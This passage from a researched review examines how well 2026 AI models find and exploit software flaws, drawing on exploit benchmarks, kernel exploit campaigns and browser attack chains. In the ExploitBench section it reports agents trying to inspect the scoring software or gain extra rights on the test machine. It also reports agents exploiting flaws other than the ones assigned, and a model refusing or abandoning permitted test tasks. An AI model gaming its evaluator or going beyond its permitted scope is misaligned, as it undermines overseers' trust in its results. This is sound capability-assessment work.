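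Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Some were 15 or 20 years old. The team usually gives a high rating when a crash shows a dangerous type of memory error, and assumes that an attacker could exploit the error with enough effort. A flaw can therefore be rated high without anyone having a working exploit. When the model looked for sandbox escapes, the team let it alter the code inside the sandbox, to imitate an attacker who had already taken over that part of the browser.

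The team gives much of the credit to its own software, which assigned the model particular files, ran its test cases, removed duplicates and passed the results to the right engineers. The same system had already found many unknown flaws with Opus 4.6. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose from 20–30 in 2025 to 60–70 in February and March 2026, then to 423 in April. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. The April jump coincided with the new model, but also with a mature system and far more work.

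Differences in how the model was used help explain why the two verdicts differ. Stenberg received a single report on a small program that several AI tools had already searched. Mozilla ran the model many times on a very large program, with a system that its own engineers had adapted to the code. Stenberg and Mozilla agree that all the flaws were of kinds people already knew.

### How the findings held up

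As of April, Anthropic's contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. Later checks were less favourable. Anthropic reported that by May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be both real and of high or critical severity. If that rate held for all 6,202 findings with such ratings at the time, nearly 3,900 would be serious flaws.

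Developers were even stricter about severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Of the findings whose severity both Claude and the program's developers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the developers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Garrity suspects that Claude applied a generic standard without knowing enough about each program.

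The number of genuine flaws also depends on who judges them. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), its Claude models had together produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and accepted 94.2% as real, including flaws somebody else had already reported and mistakes the developers don't intend to fix. Curl's developers accepted one finding in five because they counted only behaviour that broke their own security rules, and a documented limitation doesn't break them.

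*Mythos and Cybersecurity* argued that nobody could tell whether the showcased examples were representative without knowing the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output. The dashboard still doesn't show that rate if the model discards weak reports before any person sees them, as it did in the April study. Reviewers also prioritize findings that seem severe.

By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to developers and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. In June, when even fewer had been patched, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the data "fishy" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Real flaws can go unpatched because developers are short of time, and Anthropic says that human review limits how quickly it can report them. But Garrity's check in September found problems with the records. The ledger listed 202 findings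 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, while the dashboard listed 421 patches. Developers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

Since April, Anthropic has published details of many more cases. The dashboard now lists official records for flaws in the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and the database PostgreSQL, among others. The flaws include logic errors that let an intruder bypass a chat program's login or forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. The certificate flaws are mistakes in how programmers implemented encryption, not weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, so they remain at level 2. Because the list combines the work of several Claude models, it is stronger evidence that Anthropic's method finds real flaws than that Mythos Preview was essential.

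### A clearer lead in exploitation than in discovery

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and reached different conclusions about the two skills. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some early comparisons had made the two models look equal, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the use of an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly to tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

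Epoch AI found no public benchmark for discovering flaws that was still hard enough to separate the best models. It looked instead at the number of published high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 organisations, which exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, and a rise in spending could have produced much of the increase even without a better model. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models, but offers no comparison to support this.

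Epoch AI thought the model's advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Later figures from developers cast some doubt on its severity ratings, though they include no comparison with older models. An ability to build exploits would help reduce false alarms, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. That ability would also explain why Mythos Preview's lead was easier to see in exploitation than in discovery, where a system using other models could match many of Anthropic's results.

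Anthropic's later model Mythos 5, released in June, was modestly better than Mythos Preview on security benchmarks. In a version of Anthropic's open-source test, it caused a crash 80% of the time, against 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the next version, Mythos 5.1, matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal security tests.

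## ExploitBench and ExploitGym: measuring how well models build exploits

In April, Anthropic chose which of Mythos Preview's exploits to describe and mostly did not count the failures. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, scores the results by a fixed procedure, and counts failures as well as successes. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic report by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), says that no public exploit benchmark at the time was hard enough to measure the model. Two harder ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared in May, and Epoch AI credits them with revealing large gaps between models in its combined index.

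### Sixteen capabilities in one browser engine

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and many server programs. V8 is hard to exploit. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws against the version of V8 in use, even though the flaws are public.

The model gets V8's source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no proof of concept. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool, and it makes three separate attempts at each flaw. V8's mitigations stay on, including a sandbox inside the engine that confines an attacker to the area of memory that holds a web page's objects.

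Lee and Brumley score 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers, so that a near miss looks different from a complete failure. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model got at least this far in one of its three attempts:

| Tier | What the model achieved | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
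| 4 | Triggered the flaw, for example by causing a crash | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| 3 | Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | Reached beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Redirected the program to a place of the tester's choice | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Ran code of its own choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top tier is arbitrary code execution, which is what attackers usually want. Cheng and colleagues compare it to taking over a browser tab, which is still less than taking over the computer. The five other models tested did no better than Opus 4.7 at any tier above the lowest. Most models that gained some control inside the sandbox could not escape it, but Mythos Preview escaped on 21 flaws and reached the top tier on 18 of them.

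A program does all the scoring, and Lee and Brumley designed it assuming that models would try to cheat. To prove that it can read protected memory, for example, an exploit has to return a random number that the scoring program has just put there. The numbers and the memory layout change between rounds, and an exploit must succeed in all three to get credit. The scoring program also uses its own copy of V8, which the model can't alter.

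In the main test, 429 submissions contained a fixed memory address, so they might have worked once but failed when the layout changed. In 19 other cases, the restrictions stopped an agent from inspecting the scoring software or gaining extra rights on the test machine.

Mythos Preview's 123 attempts cost an average of about $204 each, or about $25,000 in total. That is roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it fully exploited. Its successes were fairly repeatable, with two of the three attempts succeeding on a typical flaw among those 18.

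### Eighteen flaws or twenty-one

Cheng and colleagues report 21 full successes for Mythos Preview, while Lee and Brumley report 18. The difference comes from a second variant of the test, in which the software sends the model automatic reminders. These reminders tell it to submit something if it hasn't done so for fifty turns, to focus on its best result once it has used three quarters of its turns, and to continue if it stops early.

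Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 flaws without reminders and 16 with them. The 21 are the flaws it exploited in at least one variant. If both reports use the same attempts, the number exploited in both variants is

18 + 16 − 21 = 13

so five fell only without reminders and three only with them. The larger figure thus rests on six attempts per flaw, and the smaller on three. The Decoder attributed the 21 to the variant with "occasional human hints", but the reminders were automatic and that variant alone produced 16.

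Reminders had very different effects on other models. With them, GPT-5.5 reached the third tier on 22 flaws, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because many more of its attempts ended in technical failures.

GPT-5.5 came close to full success on one flaw without reminders, and fully succeeded on the same flaw when it worked in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. That attempt cost $17.80. Cheng and colleagues count two full successes for a rival model on the public scoreboard, both with a company's own scaffold. Brumley, who works at the security company Bugcrowd, also credits GPT-5.5 with two in an article for the company. The article says GPT-5.5 got past V8's sandbox on about half the flaws, but in the paper's results it did so on one or two. It gained control inside the sandbox on about half, with reminders or in Codex.

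The two reports also disagree about who ran the tests. Lee and Brumley say that Anthropic paid for the use of its models but was not involved in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues say that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Lee and Brumley have released the transcripts for the publicly available models but do not mention releasing those for Mythos Preview, so outsiders may be unable to verify that model's results.

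### A plan that two experts had dismissed

One exploit from this test is the best evidence so far that a model can go beyond published methods. It targets a V8 flaw with a 2023 catalogue number. Previously published exploits for this flaw worked only some of the time, but the one Mythos Preview wrote worked almost every time.

Lee had privately discussed exactly this plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for the flaw, and the two had quickly dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that the model carried out the plan flawlessly "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique".

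Lee knew the published exploits well enough to see that this one was different, and the model is very unlikely to have read a private conversation. But two people had already thought of the plan, so humans could come up with the idea, though those two had doubted it was practical. The model could test each step on a real copy of V8 over hundreds of turns, which helps considerably with a plan that is sound but laborious.

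This is also one specialist's opinion of one exploit. People who sell exploits or use them in attacks don't usually publish their methods, so a technique with no public description may still have been in use. Lee doesn't say whether the individual steps were new or only their combination. The result falls between levels on the four-level scale, because the flaw was public (level 1) but the technique comes close to level 3. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model is limited to what its average source could do, since the people who wrote the best public exploits are far above average and Mythos Preview's exploit was more reliable than theirs.

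Brumley also reports that Mythos Preview exploited one flaw on ordinary PC processors, which nobody had done before, including the people who first reported the flaw. Brumley says it exploited another flaw that has no public exploit. Brumley compares the model to a well-trained exploitation specialist and ranks it above most security researchers who attempt targets like V8, but below the very best. This comparison rests on Brumley's experience, because the researchers didn't give human specialists the same 41 tasks. Bugcrowd sells training material to AI companies, so it benefits from interest in models' exploit skills.

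### ExploitGym: 898 flaws and two hours each

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 patched flaws: 520 in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model gets an input that triggers the flaw, a description of the flaw and the source code, but not the patch. It has two hours to turn that input into an exploit that runs unauthorized code. It proves success by retrieving a secret from a protected location, as in a capture-the-flag contest. The standard mitigations are off by default.

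Retrieving the secret doesn't show which flaw the agent used, so an AI judge reads the record of each success and decides whether it depended on the intended flaw. To test this method, two researchers labelled 58 records. Of the two AI judges tested, one agreed with the researchers on all 58 records and the other on 56.

| Model | Successes with the intended flaw | Successes with any flaw | Intended-flaw successes that survived with mitigations on |
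|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 (17.5%) | 226 (25.2%) | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 (13.4%) | 210 (23.4%) | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 (6.0%) | 65 (7.2%) | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 (1.7%) | 36 (4.0%) | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many of the intended flaws as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released a few months earlier. GPT-5.5 was much closer to Mythos Preview than it had been on ExploitBench, and it did better on kernel flaws, with 22 successes to 12.

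Mythos Preview's score of 17.5% understates its success rate on solvable tasks, because some of the 898 flaws can't lead to a takeover. Nobody knows how many, because Wang and colleagues don't have a reference exploit for every task. If we assume that 60–70% are exploitable, Mythos Preview solved between 25% and 29% of the solvable tasks. The test results show only that at least 239 tasks are solvable. All the models together solved 190 in two-hour attempts, and longer attempts by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised the total to 239. Mythos Preview's 157 is about two thirds of that total.

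The longer attempts lasted up to six hours. Opus 4.6 had nearly all its successes within the first 30 minutes. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours, so its results in the main test understate what it can do with more time.

Factors other than skill also affect these scores. Opus 4.7 succeeded only 7 times, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, because it often decided early that a flaw was unexploitable and stopped. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Cheng and colleagues say that all models received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and two of its researchers co-wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI and Google, among others.

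### Agents that used a different flaw

Mythos Preview got the secret 69 times through a flaw other than the one it was given, and GPT-5.5 did so 90 times. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the intended one while studying the code. Less often, it concluded that the intended flaw was useless and searched the rest of the program for another.

Wang and colleagues reasonably treat this as a sign that agents can find flaws on their own, but these successes aren't necessarily discoveries. The test uses old versions of programs, and an agent's training data may have described other flaws in those versions. A second flaw is also easier to find in old software than in the latest version, because developers have had longer to remove flaws from the latest version.

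One case is harder to explain by recall of training data. GPT-5.4 received a five-line input that an automatic tool had reported in October 2025, after the model's training data ended. The input crashed only a version of V8 that developers use to find bugs, and produced a harmless error message on the ordinary version. GPT-5.4 worked out why the bug mattered, showed that it could also corrupt memory in the ordinary version, and built a complete exploit from it. The attack failed once Wang and colleagues turned the mitigations back on.

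### With the mitigations back on

When mitigations were turned on for every task that a model had solved, most of the exploits stopped working. Mythos Preview kept 45 of its 157 successes (29%), and GPT-5.5 kept 21 of 120 (17.5%). GPT-5.4 kept three, and the four weaker models kept none. Mythos Preview's success rate across all 898 tasks was then 5%.

The mitigations were least effective in V8, where Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 successes, compared with 25 of 107 in ordinary programs and 3 of 12 in the kernel. Specialists already knew the methods that Wang and colleagues mention for getting past the mitigations. These successes are evidence that models can apply published techniques to a particular flaw, but most of them don't show whether models can invent new ones.

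With the V8 engine's sandbox on, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of 185 V8 flaws (9%) in ExploitGym and 18 of 41 (44%) in ExploitBench. ExploitBench gave the model the patch and three attempts at each flaw, and took its flaws from a list of those of interest to exploit writers. Many of ExploitGym's flaws came from automatic testing, which often turns up crashes that nobody can exploit. Neither percentage measures the model's chance of exploiting a V8 flaw in general.

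### Smart contracts attacked after training ended

SCONE-bench, which Anthropic developed with outside researchers, tests models on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. The model has to find a flaw without being told what it is, then use it to steal the contract's money in a simulation. In May, Cheng and colleagues added 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited in 2026, after every tested model's training data ended.

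Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in up to eight attempts each, for a simulated total of $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model. This design rules out the simplest kind of memory. It also tests finding and exploiting vulnerabilities together, which ExploitBench and ExploitGym aren't designed to do.

The dollar totals are a poor measure of skill, however. A few rich contracts dominate them, and a contract that holds ten times as much money isn't ten times as hard to exploit. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from being the only model to exploit every contract. The sample was also small, at twelve contracts, and all the models compared were Anthropic's. Human attackers had already robbed each contract, so every one was certain to contain an exploitable flaw, though finding it again still tested the models' skill.

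### Between a crash and control

Two other benchmarks help show which part of building an exploit is difficult. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel, V8 and Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each task specifies which source files to examine, what kind of mistake to look for and what error to expect. The model then has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers the flaw, but it doesn't have to exploit it.

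GPT-5.5 solved 201 tasks, or 58%, and Opus 4.6 solved 106, or 31%. These rates are far above the two models' scores on ExploitGym, even though ExploitGym supplies the triggering input. The targets differ, so the comparison is inexact, but it agrees with the other evidence that turning a crash into control of the program is harder than causing the crash. The work also led to the discovery of two previously unknown flaws in V8, and Google paid a $20,000 reward for one of them.

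Such a test is hard to score. On V8, GPT-5.5 caused a crash in 58 tasks, but only 49 of the crashes came from the right flaw. A common stricter rule, which counts a crash only if it disappears cleanly in the patched version, would have rejected 31 of those 49 correct answers. Lee and colleagues used an AI judge that reads the evidence from three versions of the program, and it made few mistakes.

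*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced KEX-bench in September to test whether agents can go beyond causing a crash. Its 45 tasks are based on 40 published flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels. Each task requires the agent to produce one building block of an exploit, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen place in the kernel's memory. A program checks the result against newly chosen random values.

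Opus 4.6 did best. Without a proof of concept, it solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks and 1 of 20 Windows tasks. With one, it solved 23 Linux tasks and 8 Windows tasks. The same model exploited only one kernel flaw in ExploitGym, where it had to complete the whole attack. The gap between causing a crash and producing the required building block was clearest for GPT-5.4. Without a proof of concept, it caused a kernel error in 17 of the Linux tasks but produced the building block in only 5.

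Models may have done poorly on the Windows tasks because they depend on reading source code, which Microsoft doesn't publish. Jang and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because the Windows tasks also required a different building block and used different tools. They did find that the scaffold made a large difference. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 of the 25 Linux tasks in Claude Code and 10 in another programming agent, with the same prompt and limit on tool use. Chance also affected the results. In five repetitions of the Linux tasks with a proof of concept, GPT-5.4 solved between 8 and 13 tasks each time, and 21 different tasks across all five. The models in this study were already old by September, so its scores don't show how well the best current models perform.

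### The newest scores

In September 2026 OpenAI reported much higher results for its new model, tested without the safeguards that ordinary users face. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* with OpenAI's earlier figures for GPT-5.5, as given in Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
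| ExploitBench | not given | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 25.95% | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| V8 flaws from June–August 2026 | not given | 5.5% | 39.0% |

OpenAI reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 30.4% on ExploitGym, about level with Sol. Penligent, a security company, cites an earlier OpenAI comparison in which Mythos Preview scored 74.2% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78%.

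These percentages aren't comparable with those in the original papers. Mythos Preview fully exploited 44% of the ExploitBench flaws without reminders, so its 74.2% must measure something else, perhaps including partial progress. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 scored 25.95% in OpenAI's figures and 13.4% in Wang and colleagues' two-hour test. OpenAI ran Sol and Astra with no time limit. If OpenAI used all 898 tasks, Astra solved about 381, compared with 239 for all attempts in the original study combined.

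A perfect score on ExploitBench presumably means full success on all 41 flaws. Four months earlier, no publicly available model had managed more than one or two.

Astra's training text may have included accounts of these older flaws, so OpenAI built the fourth test from newer ones. It consists of 20 serious V8 flaws from the three months before Astra's release, and the model has to exploit them in official versions of Chrome as well as in V8 alone. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%. Memory may explain part of the drop, but the newer test is also harder, and some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit under its rules. The result still shows that Astra can exploit flaws too recent for it to have read much about. During the test, it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

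Sol's 5.5% on the same test is misleadingly low. OpenAI says that the 300-turn limit held the model back and that it scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. In May, Lee and Brumley had concluded that weaker models lacked the necessary reasoning, not the turns, because failed attempts ended at many different points instead of bunching at the limit. Sol's results qualify that argument, since its score on newer flaws more than doubled when it ran into fewer limits.

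### Supplied flaws and remembered methods

ExploitBench and ExploitGym give the model a flaw and ask for an exploit. An attacker who starts with only the name of a program has to find a flaw first, and there may not be one. The benchmarks also require only proof that the exploit works. Lee and Brumley note that a usable attack must work when the attacker doesn't know the exact version of the program, and avoid detection.

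Random secrets and changing memory layouts defeat an exploit copied with its old values, but they don't stop a model from following a published method it remembers. Lee and Brumley told the models to disregard anything they thought they knew about a flaw, but an instruction can't remove that knowledge. In the transcripts, they saw models recall general techniques, as a human specialist would, rather than reproduce whole exploits. They don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

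Developers can also train models for this kind of test. Brumley writes in the Bugcrowd article that the company already builds reinforcement learning tasks for leading AI companies, in which models find, exploit and repair flaws in real software. Such training might raise benchmark scores more than ability on unfamiliar targets, but it wouldn't support the imitation argument, because reinforcement learning isn't imitation.

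The FrontierCyber challenges, from the AI security company Irregular, are closer to what an attacker faces. They use real software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no prepared route to success. Some require the model to find an unknown flaw, and others to exploit a known one in a realistic setting. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, which had a perfect score on ExploitBench, solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none in the top category, Elite.

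## New techniques in autumn 2026: the Linux kernel, browsers and cryptography

At the end of summer 2026, the best evidence that a model could devise a new exploitation technique was a single V8 exploit, and two experts had already thought of the plan behind it. Three announcements that autumn went further. OpenAI reported that a system searching the Linux kernel had used at least ten previously unknown techniques. Anthropic published five attack chains against browsers, phones and operating systems. On 5 December the two companies announced weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption. The public evidence is strongest for the kernel flaws, which developers can test and repair, and weakest for the encryption weaknesses, because the companies haven't named the affected algorithms.

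### 948 routes to administrator rights

Heelan had asked AI companies for a count of Linux kernel exploits, and OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, gives one. In one run, which cost $1.2 million in model usage, an automated system produced working exploits and draft patches for 948 distinct flaws.

All 948 allow local privilege escalation, which requires the attacker to already have an ordinary user's access to the machine. That makes them less valuable to an attacker than the 2003 kernel flaw, which could be reached from another machine. Local privilege escalation still matters on shared servers, and as the last step of an attack, when an intruder has taken over one program and wants control of the whole computer.

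The system first used agents that OpenAI calls scouts and analysts to look for flaws. Later stages checked whether each flaw was real, assessed whether an attacker could exploit it, and wrote a patch. Human researchers then reviewed the findings before sending them to the kernel's developers, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). Privilege escalation suits automatic checking because the test program starts with an ordinary user's rights and either gains an administrator's or doesn't, so a mistaken report can't pass, however persuasive it is.

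OpenAI also gives a larger figure, 1,724, which news reports describe differently. Axios says the system "identified" these flaws, which could include mere suspicions. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026), which draws directly on OpenAI's announcement, uses the stricter word "reproduced". Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) adds that this happened in isolated environments. The system therefore triggered 1,724 flaws and turned 948 of them, or 55%, into administrator rights. Someone with more time or skill may still be able to exploit the remaining 776.

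That 55% is high compared with results from the spring. In ExploitGym's two-hour test, GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of 193 kernel flaws, about 11%. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because ExploitGym's flaws came from a fixed list, while OpenAI's system chose its own and could skip unpromising ones. But every earlier model that searched large, well-defended programs had found flaws much more easily than it exploited them, whereas more than half of the flaws confirmed here led to a takeover.

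The cost was $1,279 per exploited flaw. This includes failed attempts, unlike the $50 figure for the old OpenBSD flaw, but excludes human review and the work of building the system. Mythos Preview's attempts on ExploitBench, where the researchers had supplied the flaws, cost about $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited.

### How many of the flaws were new

*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public. If that means a third of the 948, roughly 630 were not under public discussion.

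The other 316 or so are harder to classify. Kernel developers work on open mailing lists, and automated testing tools post crashes there for anyone to read. It can take months for somebody to work out that a crash gives an attacker control of the machine, and sometimes nobody does. An exploit for such a flaw is fairly demanding level 1 work, since the flaw is public even though its importance isn't. The 630 are probably level 2, unknown flaws of known kinds, though an attacker may have secretly known about some of them.

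OpenAI reports that the kernel's maintainers are moving quickly to patch the flaws. A developer who patches a flaw has accepted that it is real, so the patches will gradually provide an outside check on the count of flaws. They won't show whether OpenAI's exploits work, since a developer can patch a flaw without exploiting it.

The draft patches deserve more caution than the exploits, because an exploit needs to work in only one way and is therefore easier to check. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious published flaws under varied conditions. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often closed one route and left others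 open, or added a fragile check that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six flaws are a small sample, and both models are older than the OpenAI model discussed above, but the finding shows a weakness in testing a patch by running the exploit again. The exploit may fail only because the patch blocks that particular exploit.

OpenAI's model also searched Firefox, where it found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. It showed that another 30 known problems were more serious than people had thought. Mozilla is independent of OpenAI, but it can give a flaw a high rating without a working exploit. The model found the 81 flaws even though Firefox's developers had already fixed hundreds that year with the help of Anthropic's models. The earlier searches probably missed some of them, and the developers probably introduced others afterwards.

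### The same system with a weaker model

The Linux search used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra adapted for security work. OpenAI released it on 5 November to a small group of approved customers and rated its security abilities as Critical, the top level of the company's risk scale. With the same surrounding software, GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 kernel flaws, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166.

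Fort argues that the system around a model matters more than the model itself. OpenAI kept the system the same, changed the model, and got 5.7 times as many exploits. The totals don't show whether OpenAI spent the same amount on both models, and a model that keeps making progress will naturally cost more to run. Even so, Fort's position is hard to maintain for exploit writing on this scale. It may still hold for discovery, or for choosing among models of similar strength.

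In June, The Hacker News (2026) listed 24 privilege-escalation exploits for the Linux kernel among the results of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security teams. The rise to 948 five months later came from more money and a more developed system as well as a better model, so it greatly overstates how much the models improved.

How much did the special training contribute? OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws, whereas Anthropic says it gave Mythos Preview no such training. OpenAI's ExploitGym scores allow a rough estimate:

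| Generation | General model | Security version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 30.3% (Sol) | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 | 42.4% (Astra) | 48.5% |

Moving to the next generation added 12 to 16 percentage points, compared with only two to six for moving from the general model to the security version. If OpenAI tested all four under the same conditions, most of the ability came from general improvements, which agrees with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. But the benchmark supplies the flaw, so it doesn't measure how much the special training helped with finding flaws, which may be where it helped most.

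ExploitGym had also shown that agents often abandon the intended flaw for a more convenient one. OpenAI tested a related tendency in an environment that included services the agent had no permission to attack. According to Bot Mutiny, GPT-6 Cyber left those services alone in 99.93% of cases without its usual safety instructions and in all cases with the instructions.

### Ten techniques that OpenAI calls new

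OpenAI says that at least ten of the techniques the system used to gain administrator rights were previously unknown. If that is right, they belong at level 3, which Mythos Preview's V8 exploit had only approached. Press reports give no further detail about the techniques, and the Axios report quoted by Slashdot cites only OpenAI for the claim that they are new.

The maintainers' patches show that the flaws were real, but not whether the techniques used to exploit them were new. Judging whether a technique is new takes someone who knows the earlier exploits well. Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, did this for the V8 exploit. Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly vouched that any of the ten kernel techniques is new.

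The claimed proportion of new techniques is plausible. Ten techniques across 948 flaws would mean roughly one new technique for every 95 exploits. Stone found two novel exploits among the 58 zero-days that defenders caught in 2021, or one in 29. The comparison is weak evidence, because Stone's sample came from real attacks and the standards of novelty surely differed. But OpenAI doesn't claim that most of the 948 exploits used new methods, which would have been hard to believe. The great majority apparently relied on techniques that specialists already knew.

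Having ten candidates helps less than it might seem to. Suppose an outside specialist would reject each one with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is then

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

However, the same company judged all ten techniques, presumably by one standard. If that standard is too loose, for example because it accepts a familiar technique applied to an unfamiliar part of the kernel, all ten could have been wrongly classed as new, and having ten examples rather than one would not protect against the error.

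As with the V8 exploit, attackers may already have used some of these techniques in secret. This hardly affects the imitation argument, because a model trained on public text can't copy a method its owners never published. The argument would be seriously weakened if a specialist confirmed that even one of the ten techniques has no close precedent in the public literature. Until then, the level 3 rating is OpenAI's own assessment.

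### Five attack chains from Anthropic

On 27 October, a week before OpenAI's study, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presented five attack chains built with an unreleased research model. The chains differ widely in their effects and in what the victim has to do for them to work.

In Chrome, the attacker could run code remotely after one click by the user. TECH+'s *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026), a Japanese news report, says the chain combined four flaws and ran the attacker's code outside the browser's sandbox. The Safari chain also needed one click. On Linux, Anthropic achieved remote code execution without any action by the user, and Ticong's *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (2026) reports that this gave administrator-level access. The Android chain got past the lock screen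 and, in a test, extracted files from a locked Pixel 9. The Windows chain had the mildest effect, a remote denial of service, which makes a machine unavailable without giving the attacker control of it.

All of this took place in controlled tests, and TECH+ notes that nobody has confirmed the use of these exploits in real attacks.

Carlini and colleagues had already reported in April that Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that chained four flaws and escaped both layers of sandboxing, but they didn't name the browser. The October study names its targets and gives details of the chains, so specialists can examine more than a hash of an unpublished document.

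The Linux chain is the clearest advance. In April, Mythos Preview had failed to exploit any of the remotely reachable flaws it found in the Linux kernel. Six months later, a Claude model had a remote attack that took control of a Linux system without any action by the victim. Such an attack doesn't have to enter through the kernel, so the newer model may have avoided the defences that stopped Mythos Preview rather than broken them.

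The Windows chain is interesting because Windows is closed-source, and Anthropic gave no details when it made claims about closed-source operating systems in April. The chain is a named example, but it is weak evidence about exploiting closed-source software because it only disrupts the machine.

These chains belong at level 2 because they depend on newly discovered flaws. Anthropic calls the exploits "sophisticated" and "multi-step", but both words describe difficulty, and a chain of four familiar steps can be extremely hard to build without using any new technique. A chain would reach level 3 only if specialists found no precedent for one of its steps or for the way they were combined.

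The range of targets is also relevant to the point about the average writer. Browser engines, phone lock screens and Windows networking are separate specialities, and a person who could attack all of them would be very unusual. Abreu and colleagues' selection route can explain much of this breadth, but not the discovery of unreported flaws. The credit the model deserves also depends on how much of each exploit chain its researchers built, because an attack that a model assembles alone is much stronger evidence of its ability than one that a skilled team assembles with the model's help. In April, the researchers had helped Mythos Preview with its most serious browser exploit.

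### Why a mathematical weakness is different

Every flaw so far in this history was a coding mistake that a programmer can correct, and a different program that does the same job may never have had it. This is true even of flaws in encryption software. According to daily.dev's summary of Anthropic's April study, Mythos Preview found logic errors in several cryptography libraries. Those libraries had implemented sound methods incorrectly.

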